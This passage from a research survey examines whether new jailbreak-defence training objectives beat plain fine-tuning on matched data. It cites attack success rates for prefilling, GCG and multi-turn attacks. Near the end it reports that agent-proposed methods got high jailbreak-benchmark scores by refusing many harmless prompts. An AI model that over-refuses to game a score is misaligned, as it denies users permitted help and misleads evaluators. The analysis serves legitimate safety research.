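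| Yousefpour and colleagues, RepBend | Moving activations away from harmful states | NPO on all attacks, SFT on two tests | Prompts, and for NPO the responses | Some attacks (white-box) |
| Irpan and colleagues, consistency training | Matching activations on the plain request | SFT on the model's own refusals | Prompts | No |
| *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, TARS | Reinforcement learning | SFT and DPO | Prompts, approximate compute | Yes |
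| OpenAI, deliberative alignment | Reinforcement learning after SFT | None | – | Cannot be told |
| Qi and colleagues, recovery examples | None | SFT with shorter harmful openings | Prompts, refusals | No new objective |
| Zhang and colleagues, backtracking | None | SFT and DPO without resets | Prompts, responses, tuning | No new objective |
| Kumarage and colleagues, reasoned responses | None | SFT on the original responses | Prompts | No new objective |
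| Cao and colleagues, Answer-Then-Check | None | SFT on reasoning without a draft answer | Prompts | No new objective |
| Yang and colleagues, proactive reasoning | None | Released circuit-breaker model | Original harmful requests | No new objective |
| Kang and colleagues, spread-out prompts | None | Random choice of prompts | Number of prompts | No new objective |

By method family, the twelve papers with a new objective divide like this:

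| Family | Papers | Ran a same-data control | Gain survived at least partly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing partway through a response | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Adversarial training | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Activation-based losses | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **All** | 12 | 7 | 6 |

These numbers are too small to rank the families, but they fit the explanation that teams run the control when it is easy. In adversarial training, a team can switch off the attack and leave everything else unchanged, while activation-based losses have no equivalent part to switch off. All three adversarial training papers with a control ran it this way.

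Some verdicts are judgement calls. DeRTa matched its control on over-refusal only after training on 200 borderline examples that the control didn't get, and its loss is equivalent to SFT on many more examples. RepBend's verdict depends on accepting negative preference optimisation (NPO) as an ordinary objective. Excluding DeRTa makes the count five out of six, and excluding both makes it four out of five, so the overall result stays about the same.

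Sample size matters more. Even if the seven papers were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for six surviving gains out of seven is 42% to almost 100%. It is also unknown whether the gains in the other five papers would survive a proper control. The share that survives would be 6 of 12 if none of them did and 11 of 12 if all of them did.

### Controls that cover part of the evidence

Three papers in the table have baselines that look like matched controls but cover only some of the data or some of the attacks.

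In their main results, Yousefpour and colleagues compared RepBend with other defences on eight attacks but left out SFT and DPO. They tested both in an appendix, on only two of the eight. One is plain harmful requests from HarmBench, and the other is WildGuardTest, a mix of plain and disguised requests from the same source as part of the training data. They trained the SFT model on the safe part of RepBend's data, which includes refusals of harmful requests.

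| | Untouched model | SFT | RepBend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, plain requests | 50.9% | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| Mistral-7B, WildGuardTest | 53.0% | 15.5% | 9.0% |
| Mistral-7B, over-refusal | 7.1% | 12.2% | 10.8% |
| Mistral-7B, conversation score out of 10 | 7.7 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, plain requests | 22.2% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, WildGuardTest | 15.5% | 10.2% | 7.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, over-refusal | 11.4% | 14.4% | 13.3% |
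| Llama-3-8B, conversation score out of 10 | 7.8 | 6.9 | 7.7 |

Averaged over the two tests, SFT achieved 90% of RepBend's improvement on Mistral and 86% on Llama 3, with nearly the same over-refusal. RepBend's clearest advantage here is that it hardly harmed the models' conversational ability, while SFT made both noticeably worse at conversation. DPO's results were erratic. On Llama 3, it cut the share of WildGuardTest requests that succeeded to 0.7% but left 71.6% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts unanswered, while on Mistral 36.5% of the WildGuardTest requests still succeeded.

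These are easy tests, though. Prefilling worked 95.0% of the time on the untouched Mistral model and 0.8% of the time after RepBend, but its success rate on the SFT model is unknown. Based on other papers, SFT on ordinary refusals would probably have resisted prefilling much less well than RepBend. The appendix table therefore supports the data view for plain requests but provides almost no evidence about strong attacks.

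The team also tuned RepBend more than SFT. They searched over batch sizes, learning rates, numbers of steps, layers and three loss weights for RepBend, while the paper lists only one learning rate and one pass through the data for SFT. SFT with a lower learning rate or less training might have kept more of the conversation score.

The second partial control is for X-Boundary, the full method of Lu and colleagues, which combines rerouting with the term that separates refusals from harmless borderline answers. On Qwen2.5-14B, X-Boundary had an average attack success rate of 14.0% over three multi-turn attacks, compared with 43.8% for DPO. Over-refusal was nearly equal, at 7.8% and 7.9%. This 30-point lead would easily count as surviving if the two models had trained on the same data, but they did not.

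X-Boundary and its DPO baseline were not trained on the same data. X-Boundary also used the single-turn circuit-breaker examples and borderline questions with answers from GPT-4o. Rerouting on the single-turn examples alone lowered attack success by about 20 points on both Llama 3 and Mistral, so those examples could account for a good part of X-Boundary's lead. X-Boundary also used a validation set to choose the number of borderline questions for each model, and the DPO baseline had no equivalent step.

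The separation term does have a same-data comparison, against rerouting without it, and its benefit on Qwen carries over to other models. On Llama 3, adding the term cut average over-refusal from 19.8% to 14.8% and left attack success almost unchanged (8.5% and 9.2%). On Mistral, over-refusal fell from 28.2% to 19.8% and attack success from 19.2% to 14.5%, but that second drop came entirely from one attack, RedQueen. This comparison doesn't answer the question in the table, because rerouting isn't an ordinary objective. (The results for reasoning models need checking. X-Boundary's over-refusal rates on two different models are identical to two decimal places on all four tests, so one set is probably a copying mistake.)

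The LATPC comparison might be a usable control, but Yi and colleagues don't describe the baseline's training data well enough to tell. They report training LATPC on 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless requests from the circuit-breaker data, plus 128 borderline questions. They describe the refusal-training baseline only as SFT on "domain-specific datasets" and cite a paper about unlearning.

Even with matched data, LATPC's training would have trouble passing the control. The full method also shifts the model's activations while it answers, and that shift accounts for most of the gain. The strongest attack on Llama 3 succeeded 87.4% of the time after refusal training, 67.9% after LATPC's training without the shift, and 13.8% with the full method, so the shift contributes about 54 of the 74 points. Without it, the model also refused 52.3% of harmless borderline questions, compared with 18.6% after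 refusal training. Mistral and Gemma show extra refusals too.

Yi and colleagues give no attack success rates for circuit breakers because those models often produced repeated or meaningless text. The omission is understandable, but it leaves one of the most relevant competing methods out of the comparison.

### What authors choose to publish

A team that runs the control and finds that plain SFT does just as well has less reason to publish the comparison, or the method. The controls in print may therefore be mostly the ones that the new method beat. Suppose $q$ is the share of published controls in which the gain survives, $p$ is the share among all the controls that teams ran, and a losing result is $s$ times as likely to appear in print as a winning one. Then

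$$\frac{p}{1-p} = s \cdot \frac{q}{1-q}$$

The table gives six survivals to one failure, so the observed odds are 6. If failures are a quarter as likely to appear as survivals, the true odds are 1.5 and the gain survives 60% of the time. If they are a tenth as likely, it survives 38% of the time. The real value of $s$ is unknown, and a moderate value would be enough to change the conclusion from "usually" to "about half the time".

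The one failure in the table fits this worry. Irpan and colleagues tested a text-based and an activation-based version of the same idea, so they had a defence to report whichever version did better. A team that had only the version with the weaker training loss would have found its result harder to report.

Reruns by other teams can help because those teams have no stake in the original method, but the results here are mixed. ReFAT and LAT both looked weaker when Yi and colleagues reran them, though that team was proposing a rival method and so had an incentive to find them weaker. R2D2, however, beat the same-data control that Sheshadri and colleagues ran.

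Selection can also happen within a paper, through the choice of attacks used to test the control or the effort spent tuning it. RepBend leaves SFT out of its main results, which could look like an example. The reason could just as well be limited space, since the paper reports its SFT results elsewhere, including some that favor SFT.

### Reasons for leaving the control out

Limited compute is a poor reason to skip the control altogether. Lu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with SFT in about 40 minutes on one GPU, while Yousefpour and colleagues used sixteen GPUs for 60 hours to search for settings.

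Attacking an extra model takes more compute than training it, which is a good reason to run GCG on fewer requests. But RepBend's SFT baseline also has no results on the other sets of fixed jailbreak prompts, and compute doesn't explain why, since each of those prompts needs only one reply.

Nobody outside OpenAI can train a matched control for deliberative alignment, because the training data is unreleased. But a team that proposes a method has its own data, so this doesn't justify the team skipping the control.

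The lack of an obvious ordinary objective is a better excuse for omitting the control, but it applies mainly to losses that train on harmful responses without refusals, and teams have found ways around it. Lu and colleagues wanted to run DPO on conversations that had refusals but no harmful answers, so they used the conversations to attack a DeepSeek chat model and paired the replies that HarmBench's classifier marked as harmful with the refusals. DPO on pairs like these would have been a useful baseline for the original circuit-breaker paper, though the data wouldn't perfectly match rerouting's. An imperfect control is much more informative than the untouched model when the paper clearly explains what differs.

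Some papers instead aim to show which complete recipe works best, which is what a developer choosing a defence needs to know. Comparing against the best released models is right for that purpose. The control is necessary when a paper credits the improvement to its loss.

Habit probably explains a lot of the remaining cases. In *SafeTuneBed*, Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla (2025) looked at 24 recent defences meant to keep a model safe during later fine-tuning, and found that over 60% used a combination of datasets that no other method in the group used. These defences address a different threat from jailbreaks, but in both areas, if every paper has its own datasets, readers can't use another paper's results as a control, so each team has to run its own.

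SafeTuneBed is a toolkit meant to fix this. Researchers can use it to run different defences on the same fine-tuning data and score them with the same tests, and the demonstration includes plain fine-tuning as a baseline. This would make comparisons much easier, but it wouldn't automatically produce a matched-data control, because a defence may add its own safety examples to the customer's data, and the baseline would have to be trained on those too.

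### What predicted success among 1,601 AI-proposed methods

Published papers are a small and selected sample, but AI agents can now produce a much larger one under common rules. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 propose 1,601 training methods for ten kinds of misbehaviour, including jailbreaks, deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs). For each method, the agents had one GPU and about 30 minutes to train a small open model. They were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or train on the benchmarks.

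For each of three to five benchmarks, the score was the share $c_b$ of the distance from the untrained model to a perfect result that the method closed. The total was the geometric mean:

$$c_b = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}, \qquad \text{total} = \Big(\prod_{b=1}^{B} c_b\Big)^{1/B}$$

Of the methods classified, 56% used SFT, 28% used preference training such as DPO, and 14% used self-distillation, in which the model learns from its own output probabilities. 63% also included a way to preserve the model's general abilities, and 24% also edited its activations. For data, 94% used templates, 88% used public datasets, and 74% used the model's own responses.

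These rates of use can't show which category worked best, because the agents working on any one problem mostly settled on the same approach. For example, 95% of the methods against power seeking used preference training. Comparing SFT with preference training across all 1,601 methods would therefore partly compare easy problems with hard ones. On jailbreaks, the agents switched from SFT to preference training about halfway through, once preference training scored better. This is weak evidence that the objective matters, since the later methods also benefited from what the agents had learned by then.

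The amount of training data was a poor predictor of a method's score on most problems. Chen and colleagues could extract the size of the training set for 1,449 methods. For seven of the ten problems, including jailbreaks, the rank correlation between size and score was between −0.12 and 0.11. Power seeking was the clearest exception, at 0.64. More complicated methods scored higher, but mostly because the agents proposed them later in a run. Among methods from the same stage, the correlation between complexity and score shrank or reversed.

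One experiment tested the objective against the data directly. It covered only sycophancy, on a model with two billion parameters. The agents repeated their search under different restrictions, with at least 150 proposals each time:

| What the agents could change | Best total score |
|---|---|
| SFT only, with public data used word for word | 6.0% |
| SFT only, with any data they could build | 4.5% |
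| SFT plus self-distillation, with any data | 18.7% |
| Anything | 26.4% |

Freedom to build new data didn't improve SFT's score, but adding one term to the loss quadrupled it. Chen and colleagues conclude that the objective matters more than the data. The experiment isn't a matched-data control, because each search selected its own examples. It is fairer than most controls in the survey in one respect, because it allowed 150 attempts to find good data and settings for SFT.

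This result is tentative because each restriction was run only once. In a related experiment on the same model and problem, repeated runs of one setup differed by more than the gaps between setups, which reached 12 points. The gap between SFT and SFT with self-distillation is 14 points, so it may partly reflect variation between runs.

The geometric mean also magnifies the difference. Self-distillation raised the closed share from 37.0% to 61.9% on one benchmark and from 1.1% to 12.9% on another. The geometric mean of the two rises more than fourfold, from 6.4% to 28.3%. The ordinary average roughly doubles, from 19.1% to 37.4%, so the objective still comes out ahead, but by a smaller margin.

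On jailbreak benchmarks, excessive refusal was the clearest predictor of a high score. In a separate experiment, three teams of agents each optimised for a single jailbreak benchmark, and a check rejected methods that refused too many harmless prompts. On HarmBench, the rejected methods closed 80.1% of the distance to a perfect score, while the accepted ones closed 28.6%. On StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests, the figures were 95.2% and 43.1%. In the worst case, a model answered only 6% of harmless prompts.

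Among the accepted methods, each team's winner did well on the benchmark the team had optimised for, but on three benchmarks the team had not used, the average change from the untrained model was close to zero.
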